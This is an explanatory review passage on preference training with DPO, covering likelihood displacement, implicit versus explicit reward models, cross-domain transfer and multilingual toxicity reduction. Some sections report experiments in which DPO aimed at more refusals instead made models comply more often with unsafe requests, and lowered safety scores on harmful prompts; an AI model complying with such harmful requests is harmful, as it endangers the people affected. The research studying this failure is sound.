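The loss has fallen because "No" is now about 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times. But the model now usually outputs "Yes". In a real network, training also changes the weights that connect the representation to each token, which pushes the probability of "No" back up. Whether "No" becomes less likely overall depends on which effect is stronger.

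### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for when the chosen answers' average log-probability falls while the loss improves. They tested whether it occurs without long answers or a large dataset. They trained models to say in one token whether they agreed with a given statement. After a round of SFT, they applied DPO to a single prompt with one pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

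| Model | Chosen, rejected | Chosen token's probability | Examples of tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
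| Llama 3 8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

A larger fall in the preferred answer's probability does not always do more harm. In Llama's largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, the probability moved to tokens such as "yes" with a lower-case letter or a leading space, so the answer's meaning didn't change. Razin and colleagues call this benign. In a smaller fall, from 0.98 to 0.39, some of the probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning, which they call catastrophic. The catastrophic cases came from pairs with similar meanings, like "No" and "Never". The same problems appeared when they skipped SFT and when they replaced DPO with IPO.

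In their theory, the update moves the representation along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors, the lists of numbers the model uses to compute their logits. If the vectors are similar, the part they share cancels, and what remains may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning. Another token whose vector points in the direction of that difference can then gain more than the chosen token does.

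For longer answers, they measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the model's internal representations at each position of the chosen answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

```
CHES = H_w · H_l  −  H_w · H_w
```

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A high score means that, to the model, the rejected answer looks a lot like the chosen one.

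They sorted the pairs in two public preference datasets by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and became more likely in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the drops, so even a pair of answers that share few words can cause them. The score partly reflects length, because pairs with a long rejected answer tend to score high.

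This result also counts against the view that the fall is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier argument that DPO must lower the chosen answer's likelihood because a KL divergence can't be negative. For any policy,

```
average of log( π(y | x) / ref(y | x) )  =  −KL(ref ‖ π)  ≤  0
```

when the average is over answers that the reference model writes. The formula is correct, but it covers all the reference model's answers, while the chosen ones are the better part of them. If a reference model gives two answers equal probability and training moves the chosen one to 0.8, its log-probability rises by 0.47 and the other's falls by 0.92. The average falls by 0.22, as the formula requires, even though the chosen answer gained.

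### Training a model to refuse and getting fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already trained as chat models, and had each write two answers per unsafe request from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both answers were of the same type, a reward model picked the better one. They then applied DPO only to make the models refuse more.

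On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts that the researchers had held back, so the damage carried over to new requests of the same kind.

This happened because both answers were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the prompts, so DPO was pushing down one refusal in favour of another, much as it had pushed down "Never" in favour of "No". Both refusals became less likely, and answers that complied with the request became more likely. Training only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal also reduced refusals. When the researchers kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead.

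The models wrote the answers in these pairs themselves, so the rejected answers weren't the very unlikely text that makes squeezing worst. Using a model's own answers may reduce squeezing, but it doesn't prevent displacement if the two answers in a pair are too similar.

The refusal test is deliberately narrow. The models trained on a single type of request, and most of the pairs were nearly useless as comparisons because both answers were appropriate. A general chat dataset contains many pairs that differ more clearly. Razin and colleagues don't expect catastrophic displacement everywhere, and they note that many developers have used DPO successfully.

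### What later work adds

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also finds that the updates against rejected answers are responsible. It explains this through curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the model changes. Ordinary training shrinks errors fastest in the directions of high curvature. Pushing an answer down reverses the sign of the update, so errors grow fastest in those directions. The paper treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same effect, which is reasonable as a description of what developers observe. But squeezing as Ren and Sutherland define it happens within one softmax, where the full DPO update can't lower the chosen answer's probability.

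Some forms of reinforcement learning may share this problem. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, which also lowers the probability of answers that score badly. The strength of GRPO's updates varies from token to token, and the thesis develops a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update. However, GRPO samples new answers in every round, including those that have gained probability, and can lower their probability in the next round if they score badly.

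### When the fall is harmless

A chosen answer is only the better of two, and sometimes it should become less likely. In the table of rewards in the previous section, answer B has a higher reward than A, but C has the highest of the three. With β at 0.1, the best policy lowers B's probability from 0.30 to almost zero and raises C's to nearly one. A developer who saw only B's probability might think training had failed. But a pair containing just A and B doesn't train the model to favour C over a much worse fourth answer, so if the probability does go to C, it is because of what the model learned earlier.

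The fall is also harmless if the probability goes to other ways of saying the same thing. A request for a short biography has thousands of good answers, so a model can stop favouring one exact wording without getting worse at writing biographies. Razin and colleagues take DPO's success in general chat training as a sign that displacement there is often benign.

Developers can't tell from the loss or the chosen answer's log-probability which kind of fall they have, so they have to sample new answers and see what the model now writes. Theory is of little help here, because Razin and colleagues could not describe in general which long answers will become more likely.

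The risk tends to be greater when a question has fewer acceptable answers. If only one answer is correct, any probability it loses must go to a wrong answer or to another way of writing the correct one. Several earlier papers had reported that DPO tends to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning tests, and Razin and colleagues suggest that those losses were a form of catastrophic displacement.

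## Does DPO judge unfamiliar answers as well as a separate reward model?

A DPO-trained model can use its implicit rewards to rank answers it didn't write. The natural comparison is with an explicit reward model, which developers build from the same language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score for the whole answer. Both versions can learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss and differ only in how they compute the score.

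The implicit reward also measures how training changed the policy. If it ranks a bad answer above a good one on a new prompt, training has made the bad answer more likely relative to the good one. Ranking accuracy on unfamiliar pairs therefore shows how often DPO moved the policy in the right direction on those pairs.

### Tests on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained three chat models both with DPO and as separate reward models. Each run used one of three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (labelled by GPT-4), Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF (both labelled by people). The models ranked the answers in held-back pairs from the dataset they were trained on and in pairs from five others, which included summaries and long answers to questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three random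 seeds.

| Model | Training data | Implicit, in-distribution | Explicit, in-distribution | Implicit, OOD | Explicit, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
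| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

The explicit reward won 52 per cent of the in-distribution experiments and over 90 per cent of the OOD ones. These percentages count experiments rather than answer pairs, so they show how consistently it led but not by how much. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward trailed OOD by 3 points on average and 7 at most. Both kinds lost much more than that when tested outside their own dataset. The explicit rewards in the table fell by 3 to 14 points, and the implicit ones by about 8 to 19.

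These datasets differ in both prompts and answers, so Lin and colleagues also tested the two shifts separately, using only Gemma-2B. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit reward did worse under both shifts.

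There were exceptions. After Gemma-2B was trained on Arena, its implicit reward was about one point better than the explicit one on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. Lin and colleagues point out that Arena and Nectar both contain chat, but so does HH-RLHF, and after training on HH-RLHF the implicit reward was five points worse on Nectar. It was also about one point better on summaries, which aren't chat. So task similarity doesn't predict the exceptions very well.

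Explicit reward models also did better on a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026). Four of them ranked 62 to 70 per cent of pairs correctly, against 55 per cent for the implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B, an open model of similar size trained with DPO. When the task was to pick the best of several answers, they scored 38 to 49 per cent and Tulu 3 scored 31. The models had different training data, however, so the way they compute rewards may explain only part of the difference.

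Slightly worse ranking can matter more when the reward is used to label new training data. Lin and colleagues gave Gemma-2B one round of DPO, then two more on its own answers. For each new prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a preference pair. The win rate against GPT-4, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers, was 10.09 per cent after the first round. The next two rounds raised it to 13.86 per cent with the explicit reward and 11.13 per cent with the implicit one. The gain was more than three times as large with the explicit reward, though the experiment used a single small model.

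### Does the implicit reward suffer because DPO must also learn to write?

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why a separate reward model should help, since passing preference data through one can lose information but can't add any. They prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and the policy can also represent DPO's ideal solution. In practice, though, RLHF with a separate reward model often does better.

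They find most support for the explanation that checking an answer is often easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple check from the preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that score best on some simple check, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a DPO model can learn to rank answers correctly without learning to write good ones. Its ranking deficit therefore doesn't follow from the fact that writing a good answer is harder than recognising one, which is all an explicit reward model has to do. Suppose a reference model's chance of writing a correct solution is one in a billion. Training could multiply the probability of every correct solution by 2.7 and scale down the probability of every wrong one equally to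 compensate. The implicit reward would then rank every correct solution above every wrong one, but the model would still write a correct solution fewer than three times in a billion attempts.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 1,000 networks of ten points each, with a valid route as the chosen answer and an invalid one as the rejected answer. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0 per cent. The DPO-trained model never produced a valid route when prompted to write one for each network.

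This result is only about ranking answers. Razin and colleagues accept that RLHF policies may still write better answers than DPO policies because checking an answer differs from writing one.

### Dependence on exact wording

Razin and colleagues' explanation is that the implicit reward depends more on which tokens an answer contains and less on what it means. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and there are four possible one-token answers. One update with "Yes" chosen and "No" rejected adds 1 to the logit of "Yes" and subtracts 1 from the logit of "No" (invented numbers).

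| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-probability | Change in explicit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | 0.50 | 0.76 | +0.41 | +1.0 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.59 | +0.9 |
| No (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.59 | −1.0 |
| Nope | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.59 | −0.9 |

"Sure" and "Nope" have opposite meanings, but their implicit rewards fall by the same amount because the update didn't touch either logit. The explicit reward model first reads the answer and turns it into an internal representation, h. One update then changes a new answer's score by

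```
step size × h_new · ( h_chosen − h_rejected )
```

The last column assumes a step size of 0.5 and treats h as a single number for how strongly the answer agrees, with values of 1, 0.9, −1 and −0.9. "Sure" gains because its representation is close to that of "Yes".

Their theorem covers the case in which every training answer is one token, the representations stay fixed, and both rewards can fit the training pairs perfectly. The implicit reward is then right exactly 50 per cent of the time on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, however long training lasts. How well the explicit reward generalises depends on the representations. It eventually ranks a new pair correctly if the boundary that best separates chosen from rejected training answers also separates that pair correctly.

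Longer answers can produce something worse than a tie. The effect of a chosen answer on a new answer's implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each answer. Each term is the similarity of the two tokens' contexts multiplied by

```
  1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0
− probability of the new token in the training context
− probability of the training token in the new context
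+ chance that random tokens from the two contexts match
```

This factor is always positive when the tokens match. It is likely to be negative when the tokens differ but each would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms often do. Raising the reward of one answer can therefore lower the reward of another that says the same thing in different words.

Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using only eight fixed answers. A chosen answer might be "In my view, the answer is yes" and a rejected one "My judgement: no". Both rewards ranked all these answers correctly, even on new prompts. When the answers were reworded with phrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2 per cent of the time, ranking nearly all the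 new answers backwards. Training on so few answers makes dependence on wording unusually likely, but the test does show that the effect persists when all the model's weights are trainable.

They also tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data, training on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. For models trained on UltraFeedback, the wording test used UltraFeedback answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. For models trained on mathematics, it used a second set of mathematics problems. The figures are average accuracy in per cent.

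| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | In-distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Changed wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | In-distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Changed wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward when the wording changed, as the theory predicts, but not when the subject changed. Its ten-point lead on mathematics and code comes largely from one set of mathematics problems, where it scored 73.7 per cent and the explicit reward 51.3. The two were level on a second mathematics set, and the implicit reward led by about eight points on code. Razin and colleagues don't have an explanation for these leads, but they ruled out two other explanations for the deficit on chat. The deficit remained when they removed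 the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they let the explicit reward use the representations of all the answer's tokens instead of only the last.

These results partly conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, who found no consistent difference between the two kinds of reward in-distribution but found that the implicit reward did worse on unfamiliar data. Both teams trained on UltraFeedback and tested on the reasoning problems in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Lin and colleagues' explicit reward scored 83 per cent there and their implicit reward 72, while Razin and colleagues' implicit reward was ahead on both mathematics and code. When Lin and colleagues trained on Arena instead, the implicit reward led by 12 points. The two teams used different models, values of β and amounts of data (roughly 100,000 pairs against 2,000). A mechanism and direct tests support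 the finding that the implicit reward does worse when the wording changes, but neither kind of reward is reliably better when the subject changes to mathematics or code.

### When should RLHF do better, and when should DPO?

After the reward model learns to rank answers, RLHF still has to train a policy on its reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare the final policies by their true average reward minus the KL penalty. They first assume unlimited data and perfect training, so the results are limited only by what each network can represent.

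| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

DPO does better when the reward model is the weak part, because RLHF then trains the policy on a faulty reward. In the bottom-right case, if the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can express the same set of rewards, DPO and RLHF tie, and online DPO can beat both.

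An example from Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, shows how DPO can fail when the policy is the weak part. A prompt has three answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The policy has only one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

```
e^θ,  e^(−θ),  1
```

It therefore can't make the first answer more likely without making the second less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. The first is better, so DPO raises θ. With β at 2, θ ends up close to 0.5 and the probabilities become about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The second answer, which is the best, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.88. The labels are all correct, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. RLHF with an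 accurate reward model would lower θ, because it trains the policy on all three rewards.

Gopalan and colleagues show that, in general, DPO finds the reward function closest to the true one among those its policy can express, and that how often each pair of answers appears in the data determines how closeness is measured. Real language models have billions of parameters but far more possible answers, so they too can express only some reward functions, though the restriction is milder.

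Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be the weak point than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only scores finished answers. Because a policy chooses each token before the answer is finished, its probabilities must also reflect how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference model is to write them.

This also affects how much data the two methods need. In a task with two-token answers, Shi and colleagues assume that the true reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, the reward model's error then shrinks like k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks like d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the errors are about 69 / n for the reward model and 1,000 / n for DPO, ignoring constants. But the reward model's rate comes from a method that searches for the few relevant features, which ordinary reward-model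 training doesn't do. A faster version of that method has a weaker guarantee, which doesn't prove an advantage over DPO at the large values of n where their lower bound on DPO's error holds.

Their experiments used safety preferences and GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half the policy's layers and supplied a perfect reward. Online DPO won when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model was mostly frozen. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, the explicit reward ranked answers better than the implicit one as data became scarcer. That may help explain why Razin and colleagues, using 2,000 pairs, found the implicit reward much worse in-distribution, while Lin and colleagues, using far more, found it no worse on average.

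### Good ranking without good writing

Accuracy measures only how often the preferred answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also benefits from clear differences between scores. Razin and colleagues found that, on average, score differences were wider with the explicit reward than with DPO's implicit reward in every category they tested. This included mathematics and code after chat training, where the explicit reward ranked fewer pairs correctly. An explicit reward could therefore be less accurate in a new domain and still be easier to train a policy with.

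A DPO policy can also get better at ranking answers while getting worse at writing them. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measured how often a 2.8-billion-parameter policy itself gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one during DPO training. At first this accuracy and the win rate rose together. As the policy moved further from the reference model, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving. The paper suggests that widening the margin between the chosen and rejected answers in the training data eventually damages writing ability acquired in pretraining. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) also shows, in simulated examples, that one policy can have both a lower DPO loss and a lower win rate than another.

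## How much of a gain in one domain carries over to another?

In the first test on a new domain, a DPO policy did better than an RLHF policy trained with PPO. We might have expected it to do slightly worse, because DPO's implicit reward ranks unfamiliar answers slightly worse than a separate reward model does. Rafailov and colleagues started with a version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, that had already learned to summarise Reddit posts through SFT. They trained it further on Reddit posts, once with DPO and once with PPO, then had both policies summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 compared each summary with the dataset's reference summary. The table gives win rates in per cent. Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token.

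| | Reddit posts, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61 | 36 | 31 |
| PPO | 57 | 26 | 23 |

DPO won more often than PPO on news, and its win rate fell by fewer points between Reddit and news, even though PPO had extra Reddit prompts to train on. This showed that a policy trained without a separate reward model can cope with new inputs at least as well as one particular PPO model. We can't tell how much of either method's gain carried over, because Rafailov and colleagues didn't report a news score for the SFT model that both policies started from. If that model had also won 36 per cent on news, as DPO did, DPO would have gained nothing there and PPO would have made the model worse.

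### From Reddit posts to news

Karouzos and colleagues ran a much larger comparison three years later. They started from two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and compared SFT with three offline methods (DPO, KTO and ORPO) and two online ones (PPO and GRPO). GPT-5-nano judged the answers against human-written ones. For the summarisation test they used 92,000 preference pairs from Reddit. These are Llama's win rates in per cent, with the change from the pretrained model:

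| Training on Reddit | Reddit | News | Change on Reddit | Change on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | | |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | +14.60 | +20.11 |
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | +44.90 | +42.13 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | +17.60 | +42.82 |
| PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −0.67 | +43.73 |

PPO's generalisation gap is −15 points, compared with 32 for DPO and 4 for GRPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods overfit to features of the training domain and fail to transfer, but the last column doesn't fit that conclusion. DPO raised Llama's news score by 42 points, nearly as much as it raised the Reddit score. The three preference-trained models ended within two points of each other on news, all more than 20 points above SFT alone. PPO's gap is negative because PPO left Llama no better at Reddit summaries than it was before any training, so the negative gap doesn't count in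 PPO's favour.

Some of the gain on news probably has little to do with preferences. A pretrained model has not been specifically trained to write summaries on request, and training it to imitate Reddit summaries was enough to add 20 points.

The rest of the Llama results give Karouzos and colleagues more support. They ran each offline method twice on the Reddit pairs, once after SFT on Reddit summaries and once from the pretrained model. The two DPO runs had win rates of 58 and 38 per cent on news, the KTO runs 51 and 41, and the ORPO runs 48 and 35. The offline runs averaged about 45 per cent, against 59 for the two online methods, perhaps because online methods learn from the policy's own current answers. Offline training therefore transferred less reliably on Llama, but it rarely did harm, since only one of the six runs finished below SFT alone, and by less than a point.

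The methods rank in a different order on OLMo. The pretrained model's win rate was 42 per cent on Reddit and 39 per cent on news, and DPO on the Reddit pairs changed neither score by more than three points. DPO's gap was close to zero because the model had learned almost nothing. GRPO added nine points on Reddit but fewer than four on news. An ORPO run had the best news score from Reddit data alone, at 54 per cent, so an offline method transferred best on this model. Since two models of similar size rank the methods differently, neither ranking is a reliable guide to a third model.

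### Cooking questions and harmful requests

In the second test, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on questions from Reddit's AskEngineers forum and tested them on questions from AskCulinary. The gaps were small for every method. Llama's two DPO runs had gaps of −0.7 and 2.1 points, which looks like almost perfect transfer.

The scores before training, however, suggest that hardly any of the gain carried over. The pretrained Llama already won 61.37 per cent of comparisons on cooking questions, and the DPO models won 61.45 and 61.96 per cent. On engineering questions, they had gained about six and nine points. The gap was small only because Llama had started out better at cooking questions. OLMo's cooking score also stayed within a point of its starting value.

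The standard judge's win rates may also have been too high, since they fell under the second judge described earlier, which penalised engineering-style answers. When asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey, the pretrained Llama answered that they flavour the gravy. After DPO on engineering questions, it answered that they keep the bird from sticking to the pan and soak up fat that would otherwise smoke. The model had carried over its way of explaining things from the engineering data, though a cook might still find the answer useful.

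The third test used harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The models were trained on requests about cybercrime and tested on requests about violence and physical harm, and an automated moderation tool from OpenAI scored the answers. After SFT, OLMo's safety score was 99.78 per cent on cybercrime and 95.64 on violence, so nearly all the safety it learned on cybercrime carried over to violence. DPO then lowered the scores to 74.52 and 63.14. This loss also carried over, and it was larger on violence (about 32 points) than on cybercrime (about 25).

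This resembles the refusal experiment described earlier, in which DPO made models refuse less often even though every pair was meant to teach refusal. Karouzos and colleagues recommend KTO as the best balance of safety and robustness among the methods that don't use data from a stronger model.

DPO does not always damage safety in this way. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained an older model, LLaMA-7B, on about 10,000 general instructions and 11,000 pairs from the same safety dataset, then tested it on two other sets of harmful requests and three other sets of ordinary tasks. DPO and PPO were the safest on both familiar and unfamiliar requests, while ORPO's safety dropped sharply on unfamiliar ones. DPO and KTO kept the most factual accuracy on new tasks.

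Janiak and colleagues kept only the safety pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. If many of OLMo's training pairs contained two safe or two unsafe answers, that could explain part of the difference, since such pairs reduced refusals in the earlier experiment. The general instructions may also have helped by giving the model a wider range of prompts. Their results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that offline methods over-specialise, although the model dates from 2023 and some of their new tasks differed from the training data mainly in difficulty.

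### Adding data from the new domain

A developer who knows which domain a model will be used in can include data from that domain in training. Karouzos and colleagues first tried this with human-written summaries, fine-tuning Llama and OLMo on a mixture of Reddit posts and news articles. They then ran DPO on the same Reddit preference pairs as before, so the preference data included no news. Llama scored 68.50 per cent on news and OLMo 66.90, higher than any other method achieved on either model without data from a stronger model. With the same mixture, GRPO reached 60.74 and 55.87.

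The order of the stages mattered. Training Llama on news summaries, then Reddit summaries, then Reddit preferences gave a win rate of 65.56 per cent on news. Leaving out the Reddit summaries lowered it to 56.82 per cent. Using SFT alone, with the news summaries last, gave only 35.22 per cent, worse than training on news summaries alone. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the last stage had overwritten some of the skill learned from Reddit.

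OLMo's improvement is harder to explain. After DPO on the same Reddit pairs, it scored 41 per cent on Reddit posts in the first run but 88 per cent when the earlier SFT stage included news, even though that SFT stage hadn't improved its Reddit score at all. It seems more likely that DPO had little effect in the first run than that OLMo learned to summarise Reddit posts from news articles.

The other approach uses machine-labelled pairs from the new domain. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, wrote three answers to each prompt. Each of these became a chosen answer, and the original human-written answer became the rejected one. Nobody judged the pairs individually, but in a check of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the larger model's summary of a news article 96.5 per cent of the time. Training on these pairs gave the highest news scores:

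| Llama trained on machine-labelled news | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 95.70 | 83.37 |
| DPO | 95.79 | 78.50 |
| KTO | 95.37 | 83.01 |
| ORPO | 96.80 | 82.38 |
| GRPO | 87.16 | 80.19 |

Simple imitation did better on news than DPO, so the comparison between chosen and rejected answers wasn't responsible for the improvement.

Unlike the Reddit data, the new data come from the right domain, and a larger, stronger model wrote the preferred answers. The SFT results help to separate these two effects, because SFT uses no rejected answers. Llama's win rate on news was 36.07 per cent after SFT on human-written Reddit summaries and 54.90 per cent after SFT on human-written news summaries, so the right domain added about 19 points. Replacing the human-written news summaries with that model's raised the win rate to 83.37 per cent, another 28 points, so most of the improvement came from using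 the stronger model's summaries.

The Reddit column supports this. Llama's win rate on Reddit was 95.70 per cent after it was trained to imitate the larger model's summaries of news articles, but only 59.57 per cent after it was trained to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts. Better summaries from another domain were far more useful for training than ordinary summaries from Reddit itself. This is also the clearest case of transfer in the comparison, and it runs from news to Reddit, the opposite direction to the main test.

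The amount of data doesn't explain the result. The full news set had 287,000 examples, about three times as many as the Reddit set, but a tenth of them worked nearly as well. With the smaller set, DPO's news score fell from 78.50 to 77.08, and the scores for SFT, KTO and ORPO rose slightly.

These win rates call for caution because each comes from comparing the model's summary with a human-written one. The human-written CNN and Daily Mail summaries are lists of terse highlights for a news site, while the larger model wrote smooth paragraphs. Training made Llama more likely to write paragraphs like these than highlights, and a language model then judged the two kinds of summary against each other. People checked the judge's decisions on the engineering and cooking questions, but not on the summaries. A newspaper editor who wanted highlights in the house style might rank the models differently.

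### The cost in variety

The machine-labelled data also made Llama's summaries much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles and measured semantic diversity, which is one minus the average similarity in meaning between the summaries, so a score of zero means they all say the same thing.

| Llama's semantic diversity on news | Trained on Reddit | Trained on machine-labelled news |
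|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.22 |

DPO on Reddit data halved diversity compared with SFT. Karouzos and colleagues credit online training with preserving diversity, which is true of GRPO, but true of PPO only with machine-labelled data, where both online methods kept more diversity than the others. On Reddit data, PPO had the lowest diversity of any method.

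Less variety among summaries of a single article may be harmless or even welcome, since 16 accurate summaries of the same text should agree. Sameness across articles is a clearer fault. After DPO on the machine-labelled pairs, Llama used the same template to summarise articles about food fads, holidays on Greek islands and football technology, opening each summary with "The article discusses" and then saying what the author argued or advised. The DPO model trained on Reddit wrote about each subject differently. The diversity score doesn't directly measure similarity across articles, because it compares only summaries of the same article.

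The main tests cover each of the three shifts in only one direction. Reversing them might change the results, because the domains differ in difficulty and in how well the pretrained models perform on them. Both models are small by current standards, and all the text was in English.

### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Gains carried over much more widely in an experiment on toxic language. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train models on 24,576 pairs of English text. Each pair had a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same opening, with the non-toxic one as the chosen answer. They tested the models on about 1,000 openings likely to provoke toxic text in each of 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Russian. For each opening, a model wrote 25 short continuations, and an automated scorer checked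 whether at least one was toxic. The figures are averages over the 17 languages.

| Model | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The larger models improved less, but Li and colleagues trained only added weights in them, less than 2 per cent of the total, while they trained all the weights in the two smallest models.

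However, the text became less fluent in all six models, as measured by a separate language model, and Aya-23 and the two Llama models used a narrower range of words. BLOOM 7.1B's scores on three general benchmarks in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese barely changed. These models were continuing text, which is simpler than answering a user's request, so the results don't show how a chat assistant would behave in the same languages.

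To find out why English data worked in other languages, Li and colleagues looked at individual neurons in mGPT. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines what text activates it, and a value vector, which determines which next tokens it makes more likely. They trained a simple classifier to detect toxicity in mGPT's internal representations of English comments. They then picked the 100 neurons whose value vectors pointed most strongly in the direction the classifier had learned for toxicity, and kept the 36 that were active when the model continued toxic English openings.

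Many of these neurons worked in several languages. One promoted words about sex in English, Spanish, French, Italian and Russian. Toxic prompts in many languages activated the same neurons, and these activations fell in all 17 languages after DPO.

Li and colleagues also lowered the activity of the 36 neurons without training the model. This cut average toxicity across the languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the neurons contribute to toxic text in every language tested, and suppressing them is enough to remove most of it. But DPO changes many other weights too, and the experiment doesn't show that these 36 neurons account for all of DPO's effect.

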